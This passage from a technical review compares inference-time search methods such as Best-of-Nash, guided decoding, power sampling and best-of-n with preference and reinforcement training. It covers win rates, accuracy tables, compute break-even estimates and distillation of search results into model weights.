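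*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes a selection rule for such cases called Best-of-Nash. It draws N responses and uses a preference model to estimate the probability that each one beats each of the others. It then calculates the equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a response and win with the estimated probabilities. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of being picked, such that no single response beats a random pick more than half the time. The method returns one response picked at random with these probabilities.

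For example, suppose D beats E 60% of the time, E beats F 70% of the time and F beats D 80% of the time. The equilibrium gives D a probability of 1/3, E 1/2 and F 1/6. Against this mixture, D wins

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.5

and the same calculation gives 0.5 for E and F. A system that always returned D would lose to F 80% of the time. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium gives it a probability of 1.

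The researchers tested the method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset, with the pair shown in both orders. The table gives win rates with 64 samples. The middle column is for a simpler rule that uses the same preference model and returns the answer with the highest average probability of beating the others.

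| Dataset | Reference model | Highest average | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (Reddit summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

On the summaries, Best-of-Nash came close to a DPO-trained version of the same model. But each dataset had only 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and either method could be better by several points. Hosseini and colleagues consider a direct comparison on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback unfair because the DPO model had trained on both. That training data also suggests the model had little or no preference training on summaries, which would make it a weak baseline on the only dataset where they compared the two methods.

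Most of the improvement did not depend on the equilibrium. In 73.8% of the 64-sample sets, the response with the highest average also beat every other response, so both rules returned the same answer. A cycle at the top could have occurred only in the other 26.2%. Hosseini and colleagues reply that this agreement depends on the data, and that the simpler rule has no guarantee when a cycle occurs.

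Best-of-Nash has only a weak guarantee. With enough samples, no opponent beats it with probability above 0.5 + 1.5εC, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model's probabilities and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. In the report's three-response example, the rarest response has a probability of 0.05, so C = 20 and the guarantee is meaningful only if ε is below 1.7 percentage points. A real language model has far rarer responses, so ε would have to be much smaller.

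Pairwise judgments may still be useful when preferences contain no cycles. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same four-billion-parameter network and the same HelpSteer2 pairs. With 128 samples per prompt, the reference model's win rate rose from 47% to 64% with best-of-n and to 68% with Best-of-Nash, which uses the pairwise model. Best-of-Nash needed 8,128 comparisons per prompt, whereas best-of-n needed 128 scores.

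The closest they came to a fair comparison of search and training was on HelpSteer2 with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. They trained it with Nash-MD, an algorithm that seeks the same kind of equilibrium by changing the model's weights. Training and search used the same eight-billion-parameter preference model. Training raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, and Best-of-Nash raised it to 50.5%, more than twice the gain. But they did only one training run, with one set of hyperparameters, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Search also needed 2,016 pairwise judgments per prompt from the preference model, which is 13 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

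### Guided decoding against DPO

The results for guided decoding vary more widely. Shen and colleagues, who developed LLMdoctor, compared five methods with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. All used a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-4o judged the answers to 300 prompts. The five methods include Transfer-Q, which estimates a token's value with the help of a model that has already had preference training, and CARDS, which accepts or rejects a response segment by segment according to its reward.

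| Method | Win rate against DPO, ties counting half |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 26% |
| Transfer-Q | 33% |
| CARDS | 42% |
| GenARM | 52% |
| LLMdoctor | 61% |

With 300 prompts, the standard error is nearly three points. The paper reports error margins of about 0.3 points, which are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. GenARM is therefore indistinguishable from DPO here, while LLMdoctor's lead is too large to be chance. However, LLMdoctor's developers ran the test, so the comparison is not independent.

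The ranking agrees with the theory of guided decoding. ARGS, which came last, applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, while GenARM and LLMdoctor each train a model specifically to guide token choice. Both of these guiding models learn from preference data, so the results don't show that preference training is unnecessary.

Shen and colleagues also used a seven-billion-parameter guide to steer Tülu 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. At the largest size, guidance reached a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and training the whole model with DPO reached 82.0%. Both were compared against a fine-tuned model with only seven billion parameters, so much of the 82% probably comes from the larger model's size. The share of DPO's gain that guidance recovered could be well above or below 100%, depending on how often the 70-billion-parameter model won without either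 method.

Training can also do better than offline DPO. In the experiments described earlier, PPO and online DPO both beat it by a wider margin than GenARM did here. LLMdoctor might still beat PPO and online DPO, but these tests did not include them.

### Power sampling and the claim that it matches reinforcement learning

The boldest claims for search are about mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning bases the reward on checkable answers. Those results are only indirect evidence about preference training, but they do test whether a model already has the abilities that training seems to add.

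Power sampling needs neither a reward model nor a checker. It aims to draw responses from the reference distribution raised to a power α and rescaled, which makes responses that were already likely under the model much more likely. With α = 4, a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is the tilted distribution for a reward equal to the model's own log-probability.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Suppose one first token leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Sampling from the power distribution at α = 4 gives the first token 84% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much larger than 3 × 0.2⁴. Sampling at the matching temperature of 0.25 gives the second token 84% of the time, because that token's total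 probability is 0.6, and 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates the power distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of the model's answer. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. For answers of 679 tokens, the average in one of the paper's experiments, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

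On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. The same model reached 78.5% after GRPO training on similar problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, power sampling solved 57.3% of the problems, compared with 53.7% for the trained model. Karan and Du conclude that sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning on the kind of problem used in training and can beat it on other kinds.

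Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy on MATH500 to 69.0% without extra computation, which accounts for much of power sampling's gain. Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's advantage over ordinary sampling, but 61% of its advantage over low-temperature sampling. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so the programming comparison also tests how well that training transfers.

GRPO training barely worked on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. It raised MATH500 accuracy from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling solved 73.2% of the HumanEval problems, but its lead of nearly 60 points mostly reflects the trained model's low score, since sampling at a low temperature alone solved 58.5%.

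Karan and Du also tested power sampling on open-ended requests from AlpacaEval 2, where it raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.1% to 8.6%, compared with 7.6% for the GRPO model. They did not compare power sampling with a version of the model trained on preferences, so the results don't show how much of the gain from RLHF it could recover.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) presents a faster approximation. The model writes eight short continuations for each of eight candidate tokens, and the algorithm uses their probabilities to estimate how likely the responses following each token would be. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the average time per MATH500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and accuracy rose slightly to 75.8%. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, the method raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.2% to 46.4%. The GRPO-trained version scored 49.2%, so search recovered 78% of the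 gain from GRPO training. Temperature had little effect on this model, so the choice of baseline does not explain the result.

A simpler form of search did better in one of Ji and colleagues' tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 16 solutions and taking the most common final answer solved 78.9% of MATH500 problems, slightly more than GRPO. When they applied power sampling to the GRPO-trained DeepSeek model, its MATH500 accuracy rose by only one point, to 50.2%, which suggests that training had already made much of the same change.

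### Harder problems and borrowed tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO directly from the base model and tested it on MATH-500 and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They limited every method to 8,192 tokens. The table compares their results with one of Karan and Du's. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most likely next token.

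| Experiment | Starting point | Start | Power sampling | GRPO | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, MATH500 | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% |
| Karan and Du, MATH500 | Low temperature | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 61% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH-500 | Temperature 0.6 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2024–25 | Greedy decoding | 15.0% | 11.7% | 23.0% | None |

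Search also recovered only a small share of the trained model's gain on MATH-500 for the other two models tested, at 19% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-8B did worse with power sampling than with greedy decoding on both years of AIME.

The researchers then asked how much of the trained model's behaviour the base model needs. At each position, they used the trained model's most likely next token if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. This recovers 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

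This method is a diagnostic and cannot replace training, because it runs the trained model at every step. It shows that a few token choices can redirect a long solution. The resulting answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's. About 250 of those tokens came from the trained model. The base model gave each of them a probability of at most one half, because it assigned a higher probability to another token. Its chance of sampling all 250 on its own is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁵⁰.

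Some of the borrowed choices were easy to imitate. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. Later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at certain kinds of positions lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, so a short list of special words would not reproduce them.

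### Whether the power distribution is a good target

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) find evidence that power sampling could underperform both because its algorithms sample inaccurately from the power distribution and because the distribution itself is a poor target.

Power-SMC is the version that keeps many partial responses and resamples them according to their weights. In tests with 64 partial responses, the effective sample size fell to about eight within 64 tokens of each reset, and by the end the surviving responses came from only six distinct openings. Changing α should have had a large effect on how likely the results were, but it had little. Tests of the rewriting algorithm suggest that it, too, mostly moves towards likelier text and does not explore the whole distribution.

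They then built a cruder method that runs 16 responses in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of problems, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Plain best-of-16, scored by average log-probability per token, reached 67.2%. So most of the benefit on this benchmark seems to come from selecting likely text.

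Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models to match the power distribution, using the base model's log-probability as the reward in an RLOO-style algorithm. This training gave the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B the best accuracy of any method they tried. It scored 78.4% on MATH500, against 75.4% with low temperature, and 41.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 35.1%. But Phi-3.5-mini did worse on MATH500 with this training than with Power-SMC, and training the Qwen base model collapsed into answers that were far too short.

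This target predictably leads to short answers because each additional token lowers a response's probability. If the tokens have an average probability of 0.9, 100 more make a response about 38,000 times less likely. Ordinary sampling still produces long responses because there are so many of them. Raising probabilities to the fourth power increases that factor to about 2 × 10¹⁸, which the number of long responses may no longer offset. Talwar and colleagues argue that the existing samplers avoid this failure only because they never reach their target.

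### Why the studies disagree

Power sampling fails on AIME because it doesn't pick out the correct answers, not because the base model can't produce them. In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues found that four attempts by the four-billion-parameter base model included a correct answer for 20.8% of the problems, while the trained model was right 19.8% of the time with one attempt. A perfect selector choosing among four base-model answers would therefore have recovered the whole gain. The trained model also improves with more attempts, to 29.6% with four.

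Likelihood is a better guide on easier problems, because when a model is usually right, its likelier answers tend to be correct and favouring them helps. On AIME, however, the base model was wrong nine times out of ten. Even on MATH-500, power sampling mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Over eight runs, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling, compared with 408 with ordinary sampling.

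Majority voting did much better than power sampling on AIME. The most common answer among 16 base-model samples was correct on 20 of the 120 problems, or 16.7%, which recovers about 72% of the gain in single-answer accuracy from training. That estimate is rough because it depends on so few problems. The trained model also improved with voting, reaching 25.8%. Still, the result shows that search can help on AIME even though power sampling failed there. Voting requires answers that can be counted as identical, so it can't be applied directly to essays or conversations.

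The studies also differ in answer length. In Karan and Du's MATH500 experiment, answers averaged 671 tokens from the GRPO model and 600 from the base model. In the AIME experiment, training doubled the average from 3,248 tokens to 6,504, partly by adding checks and corrections. Favouring likely text does not particularly encourage these additions. It may encourage repetition instead, since repeated text is easy to predict. Power sampling raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

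The preference studies also depend on an AI judge, which may reward style or length, whereas a mathematics checker gives the same verdict however an answer is written. The HH-RLHF comparison reports raw win rates, so LLMdoctor's 61% could include some benefit from length. Search may also have an advantage if the preference model it uses to choose answers favors the same kinds of answers as the judge. This advantage is less of a concern in the Nash-MD comparison, because the trained model learned from the same preference model that guided the search.

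The strength of the trained baseline probably explains more of the variation in recovery than any other factor. Search looked best where training had achieved little, as with Phi-3.5-mini, or where the trained model came from a single untuned run, as with Nash-MD. It recovered much less on MATH-500 when GRPO added 13 points to a model that was already sampling at a sensible temperature. *WebGPT* and *AlpacaFarm* fit the same pattern. PPO lost to best-of-n in *WebGPT*, where it won 58% of comparisons with its starting model, and beat best-of-n in *AlpacaFarm*, where it raised the win rate by 11 points. These experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a high recovery is hard to interpret without evidence that the trained model was good.

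## What search costs, and training a model on its results

A developer pays for preference training once but for search on every answer. If both gave equally good answers, which was cheaper would depend on the number of queries.

### A break-even example

Suppose the language model, reward model and value network are the same size and all responses are equally long. Let one forward pass over a response be the unit of computation. Generating a response takes one unit, and so does scoring it. A training update on a response takes about three units, one for the forward pass and about two for computing the gradients.

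For each response, PPO uses one unit of compute each for generation, the reward model, the reference model and the value network, and three units each to update the policy and the value network. That is 10 units per response, or 10 million for a run on 1 million responses. The trained model still answers a query with one unit. Best-of-16 uses 16 generations and 16 scorings per query, which is 31 units more, so PPO uses less total compute after about 320,000 queries.

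| n | Extra units per query | Queries at which PPO becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1,430,000 |
| 16 | 31 | 320,000 |
| 64 | 127 | 79,000 |
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 4,900 |

A service that answers a million queries a day would pass the best-of-16 threshold in under eight hours. But for researchers who only want to test a method, running best-of-16 on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval adds about 25,000 units, or 1/400 of the PPO run.

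DPO takes less computation than PPO. Each pair takes two reference passes and two training passes, or 8 units, so 100,000 pairs take 800,000 units. Best-of-16 uses that much extra computation in about 26,000 queries.

### What the count leaves out

A unit of generation takes longer than a unit of scoring, because the model writes tokens one after another but can score a finished response in a single pass. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) calls generation the main bottleneck of online RLHF, and it makes up an even larger part of search. If generation took five times as long as any other forward pass, PPO would take less total time than best-of-16 after about 154,000 queries.

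Parallel hardware can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, point out that a system using best-of-n can produce only 1/n as many answers, even when it draws the samples in parallel. On a single GPU, Li and colleagues found that best-of-5 took 4.1 times as long as one ordinary answer with a 6.7-billion-parameter model and 7.3 times as long with a 13-billion-parameter one. *TreeBoN* (2024), the tree search they tested, drops low-reward branches early. It saved some time with Llama-3-8B but none with these two models.

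Some of the factors this calculation leaves out favour search. With a reward model a tenth the size of the language model, the best-of-16 threshold rises to about 550,000 queries. Failed training runs also raise the threshold, and five failures before a success would bring the original figure to 1.9 million. According to the RLHF Book, single test runs in research on large-scale reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, and the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000, though both figures are for reasoning models, not preference training. PPO also needs memory for four networks and for the gradients of two of them during training, whereas best-of-n needs memory for the reward model for as long as the service runs.

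A developer can also use fewer samples on easy queries. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) found that a two-billion-parameter Gemma model needed few samples on easier mathematics problems and more on harder ones. If 10% of queries needed 16 samples, and the system could recognise them in advance and use one sample for the rest, search would add only 3.1 units on average and the threshold would be 3.2 million queries.

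### Fine-tuning on the winners

A developer can instead run the search in advance and train the model to give the best answers directly. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates n responses to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the chosen responses with the ordinary next-token loss. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes the method as very widely used but poorly documented. Developers apply it after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or both.

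With enough data and a flexible enough network, training a model on the search results reproduces the best-of-n distribution. In the three-response example, a model that imitated best-of-4 perfectly would earn the same average reward, 0.95, from a single sample. For best-of-16, each training prompt takes 16 units of compute for generation, 16 for scoring and 3 for training. Using 100,000 prompts takes 3.5 million units, so after about 113,000 user queries, distillation has used less total compute than running the search for every query.

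Repeating the procedure is more efficient than using a large n. Sampling four responses from a perfect copy of best-of-4 and keeping the best is the same as best-of-16 from the original model, which returns C 56% of the time. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 therefore match best-of-1,024. They take 70 units per prompt, compared with 2,051 for drawing 1,024 samples at once and training on the winner. Each round starts from a better model, so training can reach answers that were too rare to sample at the beginning. It also reaches the reward model's rarer errors, as best-of-1,024 would, and copying mistakes carry over to the next round.

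### Matching the best-of-n distribution

Fine-tuning on the winning samples works less well in practice than in theory. Gui and colleagues found that it improved their model only marginally, and Amini and colleagues found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. One reason is that it discards the losing samples.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains on both the best and the worst of n samples. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by nF^(n−1), where F is the share of reference samples that score no higher. The log-ratio of the best sample should therefore exceed that of the worst by n − 1 times the difference in log F. On average, log F is −1/n for the best sample and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the average gap is

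(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is about 18. BoNBoN uses a squared loss, like IPO's, to pull the gap towards this value. Used alone, this loss let the probabilities of both responses fall and tended to make very long responses more likely. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winner, which keeps its probability up.

Another approach uses reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the best-of-n multiplier is (n − 1) log F plus a constant, so best-of-n is the tilted distribution for the reward log F with β = 1/(n − 1). Amini and colleagues and Sessa and colleagues both use this result, and estimate F by sampling responses from the reference model and counting how many score lower. Raising n changes only β, so it requires no extra samples. Amini and colleagues found that 250 samples per prompt gave essentially the same estimate as 600, and that training with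 32 was still competitive.

The logarithm makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF.

The BOND method combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on winners, because fine-tuning alone can spread probability over too many responses and reinforcement learning alone can concentrate it on too few. The practical version repeatedly imitates best-of-2 and needs three samples per prompt, one from the current policy and two from a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. The policy's sample receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the others, and 0 otherwise. A median response loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average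 reward is −log 2, which equals log F for F = 0.5.

With a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, BOND achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than a REINFORCE baseline did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

### How much one sample keeps

The share of search's gain that survives distillation varies between experiments:

| Experiment | Before | With search | One sample after distillation | Share kept |
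|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues, dialogue win rate | 50% | 88.9% | about 85% | about 90% |
| Amini and colleagues, reward for one summary | 3.08 | 9.18 | 6.79 | 61% |
| Tomihari and Sato, MATH500, ordinary sampling | 50.8% | 71.4% | 64.3% | 66% |
| Tomihari and Sato, MATH500, low temperature | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.2% | All |

Gui and colleagues trained their model on the best and worst of eight samples. Best-of-8 has a theoretical win rate of 88.9%, and best-of-6 would win about 85% of the time. The reward model that ranked the samples was also the judge, so the 90% measures how well the trained model copied the search, not how much people would prefer its answers.

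Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to imitate best-of-100 on Reddit summaries, using a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Best-of-100 scored highest at every sampling temperature, and the distilled model came closest to it. The distilled model clearly beat PPO at low temperatures and performed about the same at high ones. The 61% comes from a single post they chose as an illustration. The distilled model was trained only on posts about relationships but did about equally well on other topics.

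Tomihari and Sato distilled power sampling, which needs no reward model, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power-sampled answers to only 500 problems. At low temperature, a single answer from the distilled model was about as accurate as power sampling from the original. The 0.8-point difference is within the variation between runs.

Distillation helped less when followed by search. The distilled model led the original by 3.9 points when each gave one low-temperature answer. The lead fell to 1.2 points (76.8% against 75.6%) when each gave four answers and search kept the one with the highest per-token likelihood under the original model. Training that improves a single answer may therefore add little to a system that already searches.

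### Training a model for search

The best model for one sample can be a poor model for search. Suppose that one model always gives response B, which has a reward of 1. Another gives A, with a reward of 0, 70% of the time and C, with a reward of 2, the other 30%. With one sample, the first model earns 1 and the second 0.6. With best-of-4 and an accurate reward model, the first still earns 1, while the second returns C unless all four samples are A and earns

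2 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 1.52

A model that always gave C would be best in both cases. The conflict arises when a model can't predict which of its riskier attempts will succeed.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) changes the training objective to match the search. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct, called pass@n, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Its derivative with respect to p is n(1 − p)^(n−1), and the method multiplies the ordinary reinforcement-learning update by this factor, which takes almost no extra computation. With n = 16, the factor is 13.8 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. Sixteen attempts already solve the second problem almost every time, so training concentrates on harder ones.

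The first test used a version for supervised fine-tuning, with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the MATH benchmark. Training for success within 64 attempts lowered single-attempt accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5% but raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%. With reinforcement learning, training for success within 16 attempts raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. The standard errors are around two points, so the drop in single-attempt accuracy could be due to chance.

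Ousherovitch and Tewari tested best-of-n itself only on protein generation. In one task, a model trained for best-of-4 scored lower than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning when each generated one sample (5.82 against 7.26), but higher when each generated four (9.05 against 8.02). In an easier task, training for best-of-n gave better results even with one sample, because ordinary training had settled on a mediocre kind of protein. Training for best-of-n can also make the gradients noisier, especially when n is large.

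Chow and colleagues had earlier trained models for best-of-n using a smooth approximation of the selection step. On MATH, their Gemma model's accuracy with best-of-32 rose by four points, to 30.8%, and its pass@32 rose by seven points, to 67.0%. After training, at least one of the 32 samples was correct for two thirds of the problems, but the learned verifier picked a correct one for fewer than half of those, which limited how much the better samples improved accuracy.

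These results are mostly about checkable answers. *InfAlign* (2024) applies the same idea to preferences by transforming the reward before RLHF. It reports 3–8% better trade-offs between win rate after search and KL divergence than existing methods.

### When to leave the weights alone

One advantage of search is that best-of-n works with closed models that return only text, although customers pay for every sample. Another is that guided decoding with GenARM can serve users with different preferences without retraining.

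Search also suits rewards that change often. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* notes that a developer then has to update only the reward model. Under the assumptions above, distilling best-of-16 again after every change takes 3.5 million units of compute. If the reward changed weekly, search would use less compute than distillation for any service with fewer than about 113,000 queries a week.

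Search is also easy to reverse, because switching it off restores the original model exactly. Sessa and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can make a model forget what it learned in pretraining.

The same property is a weakness when people run the weights without the search layer, as anyone who downloads an open model can do. They then get none of the improvement from search. Google's open Gemma 1.1 models avoid this problem because BOND trained the effect of best-of-n into their weights.

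Search is also hard to apply to long tasks with real consequences. Nakano and colleagues could let WebGPT make 64 attempts at a question because reading web pages doesn't change them. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can't carry out a task 16 times and keep the best result. It can compare plans before acting, but the reward model must then predict their consequences. Training can use simulated tasks, where failed attempts do no harm. Training a model specifically for search is also harder for such tasks. Ousherovitch and Tewari note that for complex agents it may be impossible to derive a formula linking the model's probabilities to the outcome of the search.
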